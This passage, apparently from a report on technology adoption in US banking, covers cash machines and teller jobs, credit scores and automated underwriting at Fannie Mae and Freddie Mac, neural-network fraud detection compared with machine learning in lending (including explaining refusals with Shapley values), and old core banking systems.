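The result also depends on whether one counts machines or transactions. In industry figures that Stavins reproduces, Americans made 6.4 billion cash machine transactions in 1991 and 11.2 billion in 1998, the highest total in a series that ends in 1999. Annual transactions had therefore reached half of that peak by 1991 at the latest, no more than 22 years after the first US machine. Between 1997 and 1999 the number of machines grew by 38%, while transactions stayed at about 11 billion a year.

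### Surcharges and machines in shops

A change in who paid for the machines explains much of the later growth. Until April 1996 the two largest national networks, Plus and Cirrus, barred machine owners from charging users directly. When another bank's customer withdrew cash, the owner received only an interchange fee from that bank, typically 30 to 60 cents (McAndrews 1998, *ATM Surcharges*). Machines in airports, stadiums and tourist resorts cost more to run because of rent, security and uneven use. Visa and MasterCard, which were behind the two networks, lifted the ban in response to these costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM) Fees*. Owners could then add a surcharge, which averaged about $1.

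As a rough calculation, suppose a machine in a shop costs $15,000 a year to run, the top of Stavins's range, and serves only other banks' customers. With an interchange fee of 40 cents, it needs 3,125 withdrawals a month to cover its running costs. With a $1 surcharge as well, it needs about 900. The average machine handled about 1,700 withdrawals a month by other banks' customers, so many sites that would have lost money before 1996 could now make a profit.

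The number of machines grew by almost 19% in 1997. Among institutions in a survey reported by ATM Marketplace, the share of machines away from bank premises rose from 33% to 42% in one year. Withdrawals at other banks' machines fell by about 10% in 1997, the first fall on record, as customers looked for machines that were free to them or took out more cash at a time.

Surcharges can't explain all of the second wave, because the number of machines had already risen by 41% between 1992 and 1995. McAndrews also mentions a growing economy, cheaper machines with fewer functions, and banks that had expanded across state lines. In the early 1990s, fifteen states had outlawed agreements that banned surcharges, so some owners may have been able to charge earlier. The federal law that freed national banks' machines from the branch rules took effect five months after the networks lifted their ban, so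 the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. But McAndrews cites machine owners who called surcharges a leading factor in their decisions, and surcharges also attracted nonbank owners, which had never been subject to the McFadden Act.

### Tellers

Teller employment in the United States did not fall for about thirty years as cash machines spread, although the machines do part of a teller's job and many people expected it to fall. The country had about half a million tellers in 1980 and somewhat more in the late 2000s. In 2015 the economist James Bessen offered an explanation that became a standard example in debates about automation. Machines reduced the average number of tellers in an urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competed for customers by opening more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also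 spent more of their time selling other bank products.

By Bessen's figures, the new branches did not quite make up for the smaller staff at each branch. The average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, a 35% cut, while the number of urban branches rose 43%. Together these would have reduced urban teller jobs by about 7%.

The claim that machines caused the growth in branches is the weaker part of the argument. From the mid-1980s, states let banks open branches more freely and banks could increasingly expand across state lines, so they might have opened many of the new branches without any machines. Stavins also cites a 1994 study by David Humphrey that found that replacing branches with machines raised a bank's average costs, though she warns that its data were old. The machines that spread after 1996 are poor evidence for or against the claim, because machines in shops replace fewer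 teller transactions than machines inside branches do.

Teller employment then fell by about a third, from roughly 560,000 in 2010 to 360,000 in 2022. Some people blame online and mobile banking, which removed many of the remaining reasons to visit a branch by letting customers deposit a cheque by phone photograph, for example. Others point to bank mergers, which led banks to close overlapping branches, and to the low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis, which made deposits less profitable. Cash machines also improved. The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1165* (2019) describes a machine that lets customers call remote staff for help cashing cheques or making loan payments, and confirms that it is not a branch.

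The number of branches fell by about a fifth between 2010 and 2022, so closures account for about half of the fall in teller jobs. The rest came from having fewer tellers per branch, which mergers alone would not explain. Mobile banking could explain both the closures and the smaller staffs, but it spread in the same years as the mergers and low interest rates, so national totals are not enough to determine how many closures it caused.

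## Credit scores in mortgage lending: quick adoption in 1995, slow replacement since 2018

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac strongly influence American mortgage lending because they buy home loans from lenders. They endorsed credit scores in 1995, and by 2000 more than half of the loans they bought had gone through their automated systems. Replacing the original score has been much slower. In 2018 Congress passed a law to open the market to other scores, but the two companies accepted no loans with a rival score until 2026, and their regulator does not plan to retire the original until September 2028.

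### Two buyers for a whole market

A lender that sells a mortgage gets its money back at once and can lend it again. The main buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the federal government founded. They bundle the loans into securities, guarantee the payments and sell the securities to investors, which is called securitisation. News 12, a US local news service, puts their share at about half of all US mortgages. If they refuse a loan, the lender must find another buyer or keep the loan and bear the loss if the borrower stops paying.

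They are therefore gatekeepers, meaning that the rest of the market must follow what they accept. Their influence extends to loans they never buy. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) quotes a 1995 guide that advised even lenders with no plans to sell their loans to follow the two companies' rules. Those rules are conditions of purchase, not laws, so a bank can use any score it likes for loans it keeps. But the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), can direct them to change the rules, so commercial and regulatory decisions are hard to separate.

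### The scorecard against the underwriters

Underwriting is deciding whether a loan is safe enough to make. In the early 1990s, underwriters normally required housing costs to stay within 28% of a borrower's income and all debt payments within 36%. When an application broke one limit but was otherwise strong, the underwriter used judgement. But defaults are rare, so few underwriters saw enough of them to learn how far a good payment record makes up for heavy debts.

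Some firms tried to program computers to copy underwriters' decisions. Countrywide, a large lender, introduced such a system in 1993 to handle more loans per employee, and Fannie Mae first took the same approach. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, call this approach a dead end. It made decisions faster and more consistent, but its designers had not asked whether the underwriters judged loans well.

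Many lenders doubted that the general-purpose FICO score would help with mortgages, where the borrower's stake in the house matters so much. Freddie Mac studied which past loans had defaulted, and in 1992 it reported that the score predicted mortgage default well. It later found that borrowers scoring below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those scoring above 660.

In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders recommending a basic review for credit scores above 660, a fuller one for 620 to 660, and particular caution below 620. Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs within months. Freddie Mac's letter came six years after the general-purpose score appeared and three years after the company's own study.

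Freddie Mac also turned its findings into a one-page scorecard, on which a loan passed with 15 risk units or fewer. In one example from Foote and colleagues, a borrower with a 10% down payment, a credit score above 790 and debt payments of more than half her income gets 30 units for the debts and −16 for the score, so she passes with 14. In another, a borrower with the same down payment, a score of 640 and debt payments below a third of his income gets 17 units for the score and fails. The old 36% limit would have counted against only the first borrower.

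A 2000 article by John Straka described a test of the scorecard on about 1,000 loans that Freddie Mac had bought from one large lender. Freddie Mac's inspectors thought the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them in a few hours, and about half passed. Underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000 by hand. They also passed about half, but often different loans. Over the next three years, loans that failed the scorecard went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed, and fell 30 days behind nine times as often. Loans that the underwriters had rejected did about as well as those they had approved.

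In 2002 Gates, Perry and Zorn used the same set of loans to compare the underwriters with two versions of Loan Prospector, the software that Freddie Mac developed from its scorecards. Foote and colleagues reproduce the results:

| Who judged the loans | Share accepted | 90-day late payment among accepted loans (all loans = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | about 0.2 |
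| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | over 87% | 0.70 |

The 2000 version accepted far more loans than the underwriters had, and the loans it accepted still performed better. The results imply that the 13% or so it refused fell behind about three times as often as the average. Both comparisons used lower-income borrowers' loans that inspectors had already questioned, so the underwriters may do better on ordinary applications. The 2000 version also benefited from several more years of data on defaults.

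### How quickly lenders followed

Freddie Mac tested Loan Prospector with a few lenders in 1994 and released it in 1995. Fannie Mae released its own system, Desktop Underwriter, at about the same time, but until around 1997 it mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules. Lenders entered details of the borrower and the property. If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. If it returned "caution", an underwriter had to review the file.

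Johnson and Tzur-Ilan collected the share of each company's purchases that went through its system, as given in its annual reports:

| Year | Fannie Mae (Desktop Underwriter) | Freddie Mac (Loan Prospector) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Freddie Mac reached half in 1999 and Fannie Mae in 2000, four to five years after release. Fannie Mae's share rose from 15% of its eventual level to over 90% in three years. The dates are approximate because Freddie Mac staff gave trade journals higher figures, including more than 75% for 1999. The plateau of about 60% understates automation because both companies had agreed to buy loans that some large lenders assessed on other systems. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) estimates that about two-thirds of all American home mortgages went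 through an automated system by 2002.

Lenders had reasons not to move even faster. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in November 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. In 1997 one lender told a trade journal that it loved the system but found it "still not cost-effective". The two systems used different data formats, and neither company accepted the other's decisions, so a lender that wanted to compare offers paid twice. Usage jumped in 1998, when falling interest rates led many homeowners to refinance and lenders would otherwise have had to hire more underwriters to handle the extra loans.

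The systems saved less time than their reputation suggests. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users with similar lenders up to 1996 and found that home-purchase loans closed three to four days sooner. Loan Prospector users turned applicants down 11 days sooner. Foote and colleagues found that refinancing times fell dramatically between 1995 and 1998, but found no such fall for purchases, whose closing dates depend on when the buyer and seller want to move. The evidence on cost is mostly anecdotal. In American Banker's *Fair, Isaac Sees Wider Use of Credit Scoring*, a Compass Bank executive said that scoring let the bank process loans faster and with less paperwork.

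### Replacing the score

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac later required a FICO score for every borrower who had one, always from the model now called Classic FICO. They began working with FHFA on a replacement in 2014, according to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026). The Credit Score Competition Act of 2018, part of a wider banking law, required FHFA to set up a process for testing other models. The process began in 2020, and FHFA approved two models in October 2022.

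One was VantageScore 4.0, from a company owned by the three national credit bureaux, and the other was FICO 10T, a newer model from Fair Isaac. Both count rent payments where the bureaux have records of them, and both use "trended" data, which track a borrower's debts over time. Two people who each owe $5,000 on their cards look the same in a snapshot, but one may have owed $10,000 a year ago and the other nothing.

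ABA Banking Journal reported in 2022 that lenders would eventually have to deliver both new scores with every loan, and that the companies would ask for credit reports from two bureaux instead of three. The first target was early 2024. HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast* attributes its postponement to concerns among industry groups and members of Congress. According to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* (2026), FHFA then aimed for the end of 2025, but in January 2025 it cited industry feedback and dropped that date without setting another.

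In July 2025 FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, announced a simpler plan that would let lenders use either VantageScore 4.0 or Classic FICO. In November 2025 the companies were still not accepting loans scored with VantageScore 4.0. They began a limited rollout on 22 April 2026 (FHFA, *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*, 2026), at first for 21 approved lenders (MBA Newslink, *Breaking Advocacy Update*). On 4 September Pulte opened it to every lender that sells loans to them, almost four years after the approval.

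FICO 10T will take longer. FHFA plans a pilot in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and general use in September 2028, when it also plans to retire Classic FICO (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). FHFA may change these target dates. The company behind VantageScore has already released version 5.0 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*).

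### What had to change

In 1995 lenders could add a score to their existing review without changing much else. Most charged their lower-risk borrowers similar rates, so the score affected whether someone got a loan but rarely its price. Thirty years later the score helped set the fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charged, and investors and insurers used it to estimate losses. Each of these uses needed attention before a new score could replace the old one.

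| What had to change | Why | VantageScore 4.0 | FICO 10T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical scores | Lenders and investors need to compare past scores with defaults | Published July 2024, extended July 2026 | Published July 2026 |
| Price grid | Fees rise as the score falls | Separate pricing from April 2026, shared grid from October 2026 | In preparation |
| Loan delivery file | It records the score for each loan | Existing field plus an identifying code, 2026 | In preparation |
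| Underwriting software | It reads the score from the credit report | Updated for the 2026 rollout | In preparation |
| Investors' and rating firms' models | They predict losses from the score | Interim policies by June 2026 | Interim policies by June 2026 |
| Mortgage insurers | They need compatible data and rules | Data standard updated July 2026 | Data standard updated July 2026, eligibility rules in preparation |

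Under the price grid, a borrower's fee depends on the credit score the lender uses. In *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026), an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, one of the largest lenders, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Before October, the lender had to subtract 20 points from the VantageScore, which gave 688. It can now use the full 708. If the higher score cuts the fee by half a percentage point, the borrower saves $1,500 on a $300,000 loan.

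### Applications and loans

Fannie Mae said that 37% of the conventional applications (those without government insurance) that lenders created in Desktop Underwriter in September 2026 included a VantageScore 4.0. The share of loans priced on that score could be different, because a lender can obtain both scores and choose which one to deliver, and some applications never become loans. Suppose 37 of 100 applicants have both scores and lenders deliver the VantageScore for 20 of them. If a fifth of applications fall through, whichever score they use, 16 of the 80 completed loans use the new score, or 20%.

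Figures for completed loans are lower. The score accounted for just over 9% of the mortgages that the two companies securitised between 1 May and 31 August, while access was limited to 50 lenders, according to *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026). By late November its share of the securitisation market had passed 20%, according to *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). The September figure covers one company's applications and the others cover securitised loans over different periods, so dividing one by another would not show how often lenders choose the new score.

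On any of these measures, lenders moved quickly once they had permission. VantageScore 4.0 passed a fifth of the market about seven months after its rollout began, while Loan Prospector took about two years to reach a similar share of Freddie Mac's purchases. A few large lenders accounted for much of the early use of VantageScore 4.0. On 14 August, United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket Mortgage each used the new score for more than 30% of the loans they sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while other lenders lagged (Finkelstein 2026, *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*).

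### Legal, technical and commercial causes

Legal procedure took up most of the four years between the 2018 Act and the 2022 approvals. Some of that time was spent testing the models, which the two companies would have needed to do under any law.

Technical work explains part of the three-and-a-half-year delay that followed. Software suppliers, lenders and both companies had to update connected systems, and the 2022 plan made the job bigger than necessary by requiring two scores per loan. The companies designed a new delivery format for this, which they published in September 2023. The 2026 rollout needed only one score per loan, so it used the old format. It also kept the three credit reports, although FHFA had originally tied the change of score to a change in the number of reports. Separating the two changes made the first step easier.

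The commercial causes of delay are clearest for FICO 10T. Fair Isaac did not agree with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on terms for publishing the score's historical data until December 2025, more than three years after the score was approved. National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025) called the missing data the final obstacle. Fair Isaac could wait because lenders were still buying Classic FICO. When Pulte opened the market to VantageScore, Fair Isaac's shares fell by about 20% in early trading, which suggests how much investors valued its exclusive position. This does not prove that the company stalled, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also cite the time needed to collect, process and test the data.

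None of these causes fully explains the delay to VantageScore 4.0. It was approved in 2022 and its data was published in July 2024, but the first lenders could not use it until 21 months after that. Industry groups had asked for more time, and without a firm date no lender or supplier had much reason to finish first, as with the settlement of share trades. After Pulte's order of July 2025, the companies took nine months to start and four more to admit all lenders. They relied on preparation done in 2023 and 2024, so the same order in 2022 would have taken longer to carry out.

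### The case for caution

Some supporters of a new score also wanted a slow changeover. The Community Home Lenders of America, which mostly represents small and medium-sized lenders, had called for years for an alternative to Classic FICO. It welcomed the long timetable for FICO 10T because its members would get data and time to prepare. A large lender can pay staff to compare two scores and update its software early, while a small one may depend on a supplier's schedule.

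A mistake by a gatekeeper also spreads further than a mistake by one bank. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that early Loan Prospector users began making larger loans relative to income than early Desktop Underwriter users, and that house prices rose faster where Loan Prospector users had a larger market share. House prices also moved more closely together in counties whose lenders relied on the same system. Foote and colleagues had concluded that the technology did not materially affect house prices, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan argue that Foote and colleagues had assumed lenders adopted it all at once.

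Letting lenders choose between scores could also make borrowers look safer than they are. Suppose 100 borrowers all deserve a score of 680, and each of two models is 20 points too high or too low at random. Either model alone gives an average of 680. A lender that always picks the higher score reports 700 for 75 borrowers and 660 for 25, an average of 690. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then charge the borrowers as if they were safer. The two real models use the same bureaux' files, so their errors probably overlap and the effect is smaller. The 20-point deduction would have offset an effect of this size, but the shared price grid removed that deduction.

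Investors also have reason to be careful, because the historical scores cover loans that the companies acquired from April 2013 onwards and so leave out loans made before the housing crash of 2007 to 2009. In private securitisations, which do not involve the two companies, issuers have typically supplied a classic FICO score alongside the new one (Sinnock, 2026, *S&P prepping for new scores' move to private-label RMBS*).

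These arguments justify testing the models, publishing the data and starting with a few lenders. They do less to justify the whole delay, because FHFA had finished its tests in 2022 and the small first group of lenders did not start until 2026. The delay also disadvantaged people whom the old score could not rate. According to Once, VantageScore 4.0 can score about 33 million more adults than Classic FICO, although many of them may not want a mortgage. It will take several years to establish whether the new score predicts defaults as well when lenders can choose between models, since the first loans date only from spring 2026.

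## Machine learning for card fraud and for loan decisions

American card issuers began using neural networks to detect fraud in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade most of the largest issuers had them. The same kind of model could have helped banks decide whom to lend to, but in 2026 many were only beginning to use machine learning for loan applications. The banks, supervisors and technology were largely the same in both cases, so this comparison is better than most for estimating how much delay comes from regulation.

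Machine learning software finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. A neural network, one type of machine learning, passes facts through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the weights in those calculations until the results match known outcomes. A scorecard gives each fact a fixed number of points, whereas in a neural network the effect of one fact can depend on the others.

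### Falcon and card fraud

HNC, a San Diego company founded in 1986, first developed neural networks under government contracts. Its president said in American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* that the networks had originally detected tanks hidden among boulders and trees. HNC launched Falcon, its card fraud detection system, in 1992, so the capability and its first use date from about the same year. Falcon scored a purchase for fraud risk while the customer was still paying, so the bank could refuse it. One of its models used fraud data from all HNC's clients, and another used the cardholder's own habits.

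The older systems relied on crude rules. Mellon Bank's system flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, including those of customers on holiday. In 1993 Mellon replaced it with a neural network from Nestor, a rival of HNC, for its 1.6 million card accounts.

| Mellon Bank | Fixed rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged each day | Up to 1,000 transactions | About 400 accounts |
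| Calls to cardholders each day | About 150 | About 120 |
| Frauds found | One a week | Four a day |
| Wait for an investigator while the account was blocked | 11 days | 2 days |

Mellon's staff went from making about 1,050 calls for every fraud they found to making 30. This is a before-and-after comparison at one bank, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. HNC and bank fraud officials said Falcon cost between $250,000 and $2 million, took 30 to 60 days to install and typically paid for itself within a year.

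Falcon covered almost 25 million accounts at nine clients in 1993. First Data, the largest company processing card payments for banks, planned to add most of its 56 million accounts in 1994, so a single contract could more than double the total. American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported that by the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest issuers and a majority of the top 50 in the United States used Falcon. It therefore took about seven years at most to reach half of the largest American issuers. According to HNC's figures in CU Times' *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001), Falcon covered more than 400 million accounts and 65% of all transactions. These figures leave out banks that, like Mellon, bought a rival system.

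American credit card fraud losses fell from 18 cents per $100 spent in 1992 to 5.2 cents in 2012, according to FICO's *Infographic*. FICO, which bought HNC and now sells Falcon, nevertheless attributes the fall to many factors. In 1993 Mellon expected its new neural network system to cut that year's fraud losses by 40%, American Banker reported. Even if every issuer had achieved a 40% cut, neural networks would account for only about 7 cents of the 13-cent fall.

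Falcon also had a network effect, because each new bank improved the shared model for the others. Machine Learning Times reports that banks must contribute their transactions to use it, and that more than 9,000 now do. The early banks did not have to wait for others to join, because the system paid for itself with only a few clients.

### Loan applications

HNC also sold neural networks for credit. HNC Software's *Form 10-K/A-1* (1998), its annual report for 1997, lists ProfitMax, which used them to estimate the profit on existing card accounts. One version predicted a cardholder's bankruptcy before any payment was late. Another HNC product used neural networks to value houses. But Capstone, HNC's product for deciding on new applications, relied on rules written by experts.

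The capability date for lending is therefore harder to determine. If ProfitMax counts, the date is 1997 at the latest. But ProfitMax could use a customer's daily purchases, while a bank judging a new applicant has only an application form and a credit report.

Almost thirty years later, FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) described a transition still in progress. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, wrote the framework after discussions with large banks in a working group set up by the OCC. The framework reports that machine learning spread more slowly in loan decisions than in fraud detection, particularly at banks, and that "a number of banks" had begun changing their practices to allow it. Some lenders start with a "second look", in which the new model reviews only applications that the old one refused.

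Few figures exist for the share of American or British lending that uses machine learning, and the best-known surveys cover other countries or other questions. Experian, a credit bureau, commissioned Forrester Consulting to survey nearly 1,200 managers in 11 countries in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific. About two-thirds said they used machine learning in live decisions, according to Fintech News Switzerland. The sample included telecoms companies, and a firm counts as a user even if it runs the model on one small product. Experian's *Perceptions of AI in lending* (2026), based on a survey of 209 British and American managers, reported that 38% of lenders struggled to see a return on their AI systems. Experian sells such systems, so it had no reason to exaggerate that figure.

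### Why the two tasks differ

Neural networks replaced crude rules in fraud detection, but in lending they had to compete with scorecards that already ranked applicants fairly well. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* tested models against the actual performance of accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. Machine learning models that used both credit bureau and bank account data predicted best, and those that used bureau data alone generally came second. FinRegLab estimates that approvals would increase by up to 4% at risk levels that mainstream lenders would accept. Nationally, that would mean about two million more card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages at 2023 levels.

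The gain for a small bank is modest. Suppose a bank approves 10,000 loans a year and earns $300 on each. A 4% increase in approvals would add 400 loans and $120,000, which might not pay for one specialist to build and check the model. A bank with a million loans would gain $12 million for much the same work. Lower default rates would add to both figures. A bank can also buy a model from a supplier.

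Lenders also wait much longer to learn whether a model works. A fraud investigator can phone the cardholder and find out the same day whether a charge was fraudulent. A loan may take years to default, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a new model cut defaults from 3% to 2.7%, a lender would need about 25,000 loans under each model to tell the improvement from chance, and would then have to wait for the defaults. A recession in the meantime could change the results.

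Mistakes also harm different people. An issuer usually bears the loss when a thief uses a card in a shop, so it keeps most of the saving from a better model. If it wrongly blocks a purchase, the cardholder can normally fix this with a phone call. A wrongly refused borrower may miss out on a house or a car, and the law protects borrowers more.

### The duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse-action notice stating the specific principal reasons. According to FinRegLab, the lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low or that she failed its internal standards. It may not leave out a principal reason, even one the applicant cannot change, such as an old bankruptcy. Guidance discourages listing more than four or five reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the lender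 relied on a credit report, so that the applicant can dispute errors in it.

*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that the notice must name the factor that counted against the applicant but need not explain how or why it did. This makes compliance easier but can leave the applicant with little useful information. FinRegLab gives the example of a model that treats moderate card users as safer than heavy users or people who hardly use credit. An applicant whose notice mentions only "use of credit" cannot tell whether to use more or less.

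Giving reasons for refusing a loan is easy with a scorecard, because each fact takes a fixed number of points off the applicant's score and the lender lists the largest deductions. It is harder when the effect of one fact depends on others. Falcon did give reasons for its scores, through a feature called the Reason Reporter that FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes, but they were for the bank's own fraud analysts. A poor reason wasted some of an analyst's time, whereas a poor reason for refusing a loan could break the law.

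### How Shapley values produce reasons

Some lenders first tried building a simple "proxy" model that imitated the complex one, then explaining the proxy. FinRegLab says these explanations are not accurate enough for notices. Many lenders now use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the model's result among the facts about the applicant that produced it.

In an invented example, a model gives 700 points to a typical applicant, who has no late payments, a card balance well below the limit and a long credit history. It refuses anyone below 620. Another applicant has a recent late payment, a nearly full card and a short history. The model takes off 20 points for a late payment alone and 30 for a nearly full card alone, but 110 for both together, because missing a payment on a heavily used card is a stronger warning. It always takes off 40 for a short history. The second applicant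 therefore scores 700 − 110 − 40 = 550 and is refused.

The late payment lowers her score by 20 points if we start from the typical applicant and change that fact first, but by 80 if we change the card balance first. The Shapley value is the average over every possible order, so we don't have to choose one. Three facts can be changed in six orders, and the late payment comes before the card balance in half of them, so its Shapley value is (20 + 80) ÷ 2 = 50 points.

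| Fact | Points lost if changed first | Points lost if changed last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly full card | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Recent late payment | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Short credit history | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The Shapley values add up to 150, the difference between her score and the typical one. A lender that started from the typical applicant and changed only one fact at a time would have put her short history at the top of the notice instead of the bottom.

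The result also depends on whom the lender compares her with. If it uses people who only just passed, and they also tend to have nearly full cards, the starting score is 670. Her card balance then loses her no points and is no longer on the list, leaving 80 points for the late payment and 40 for the short history. Federal guidance describes two acceptable comparison groups and allows other methods that give similar results, so two lenders could follow the rules and still send the same person different notices.

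Large models raise two more problems. Each added fact doubles the number of combinations to check, which passes one million at 20 facts, so software usually estimates the values. Models may also include several near-duplicate facts. If five measures of late payment each lower a score by 12 points and a short credit history lowers it by 40, the short history ranks first when the measures are listed separately. When the lender groups them, late payment ranks first, at 60 points. Lenders have to decide how to group such facts before they write the notice.

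*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study done with FinRegLab, tested explanation tools from seven technology companies along with free, open-source ones (listed by FinRegLab). Some tools reliably identified the facts that mattered to a model's predictions for individual applicants, and others did not. Many of those that used SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values, did well. A lender can therefore meet the duty with a complex model, but it has to test its chosen tool on its own model first.

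### Discrimination law and the changes of 2025 and 2026

Regulators long applied the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to both deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", where a rule that looks neutral harms one group much more than others. A lender could defend such a rule by showing that it served a legitimate business need and that no less harmful method could reasonably do the same.

This worried lenders considering machine learning, because a model using hundreds of facts might combine them into a substitute for race without anyone intending it. But a computer can also build many models of similar accuracy, so the lender can choose a fairer one. In a shorter paper from the FinRegLab study, automated searches of this kind improved measures of fairness.

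The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since removed disparate impact from its rules under the Act. The final rule was published in April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (Hosie, Johnson and Yarows, 2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that the courts may not accept the new reading, and some state laws still recognise disparate impact.

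The duty to give reasons changed much less. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew many guidance documents, including its 2022 circular on notices for decisions that use complex algorithms. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies.

Other authorities have moved towards closer scrutiny. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, and the OCC was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

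### Regulation or a modest gain

HNC's 1997 products are the best evidence that regulation caused much of the delay. The company used neural networks to manage existing accounts, where refusing a single purchase normally requires no adverse-action notice, and expert rules for new applications, where a refusal does require one. However, existing accounts also supplied far more data, so neural networks may have worked better there.

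The notice duty was probably a larger obstacle before SHAP appeared in 2017, because lenders had few dependable ways to explain complex models. But adoption was still partial nine years later, so the lack of such methods can't explain the whole delay. Model risk management can't fully explain the gap either, because supervisors expect banks to check fraud models too. However, Falcon had already spread widely when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their joint guidance in 2011.

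Nonbank lenders must send the same notices as banks but face less supervision. FinRegLab says they are more likely than banks to use models that draw on thousands of facts, which suggests that supervision slows banks' adoption beyond any effect of the notice rules. Some of these lenders may also gain more from machine learning because they serve people with short credit records, whom scorecards judge poorly.

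In Experian's survey, lenders ranked the difficulty of connecting AI to their other systems as the main barrier and uncertain returns second. That ranking is consistent with the modest gains in FinRegLab's simulations. If loan models had improved results as much as Mellon's fraud system did, banks would have had a strong reason to solve the explanation problem sooner. The modest gains therefore probably explain more of the delay than regulation does. The two causes also reinforce each other, because the cost of testing a model and its explanations matters most when the expected benefit is small.

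The CFPB's change to Regulation B will partly test whether fear of disparate-impact claims was slowing banks' use of machine learning. If it was, that use should grow faster from 2027 than better tools and data alone would explain. If growth barely changes, the result will be harder to interpret, because the notice duty remains, the courts may reject the rule, and Colorado's requirements will start in the same period.

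## Core banking systems and why they are seldom replaced

Lenders in Experian's survey said their main barrier was connecting AI to their other systems. At a bank, the most important of those systems is usually the core banking system, the software that holds customers' accounts and posts transactions to them. Many American banks and credit unions still use cores up to 40 years old, according to *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization*, a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The briefing describes full replacements as rare, although Commonwealth Bank of Australia completed one in 2012.

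### A day in a core system

Suppose a customer starts the day with $100 in her account. Her employer pays her $500 on the same day that her landlord collects $400. A traditional core deals with her account in five steps:

1. During the day, cash machines, card networks, branches and other banks send in payments. Software checks each withdrawal against her balance and sets the money aside.
2. After an evening cut-off, a program posts the day's payments to every account in a fixed order. If it posts wages first, her balance never falls below $100. If it posts the rent first, her account is briefly $300 overdrawn, and the bank may charge a fee.
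3. Another program calculates interest. A savings balance of $3,650 at 2% a year earns 20 cents a day.
4. For accounts that have reached the end of their month, the core produces statements.
5. The core sends files to dozens of other programs, including the bank's own accounts, its fraud checks, its website and its reports to regulators.

The overnight run, which programmers call a batch, suited the computers that banks installed in the 1960s. Each program still waits for a file from the one before it, so a bank that wants to post payments instantly may have to change many of the programs that use those files. A technology manager quoted in CommBank's *Align, focus and believe* (2026) said very few banks in the world have a core that updates in real time.

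Many of these programs are written in COBOL, a programming language designed in 1959 for business records. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) explains why they are hard to change. In older COBOL, any part of a program can alter any value and jump to any other part, so a small correction can have unexpected effects elsewhere. The code also contains decades of business rules, such as the order in which to post wages and rent, and many companies no longer know exactly what they are. The original programmers rarely wrote manuals, according to a Reuters article that Firstpost republished as *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017).

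### How much banking runs on COBOL

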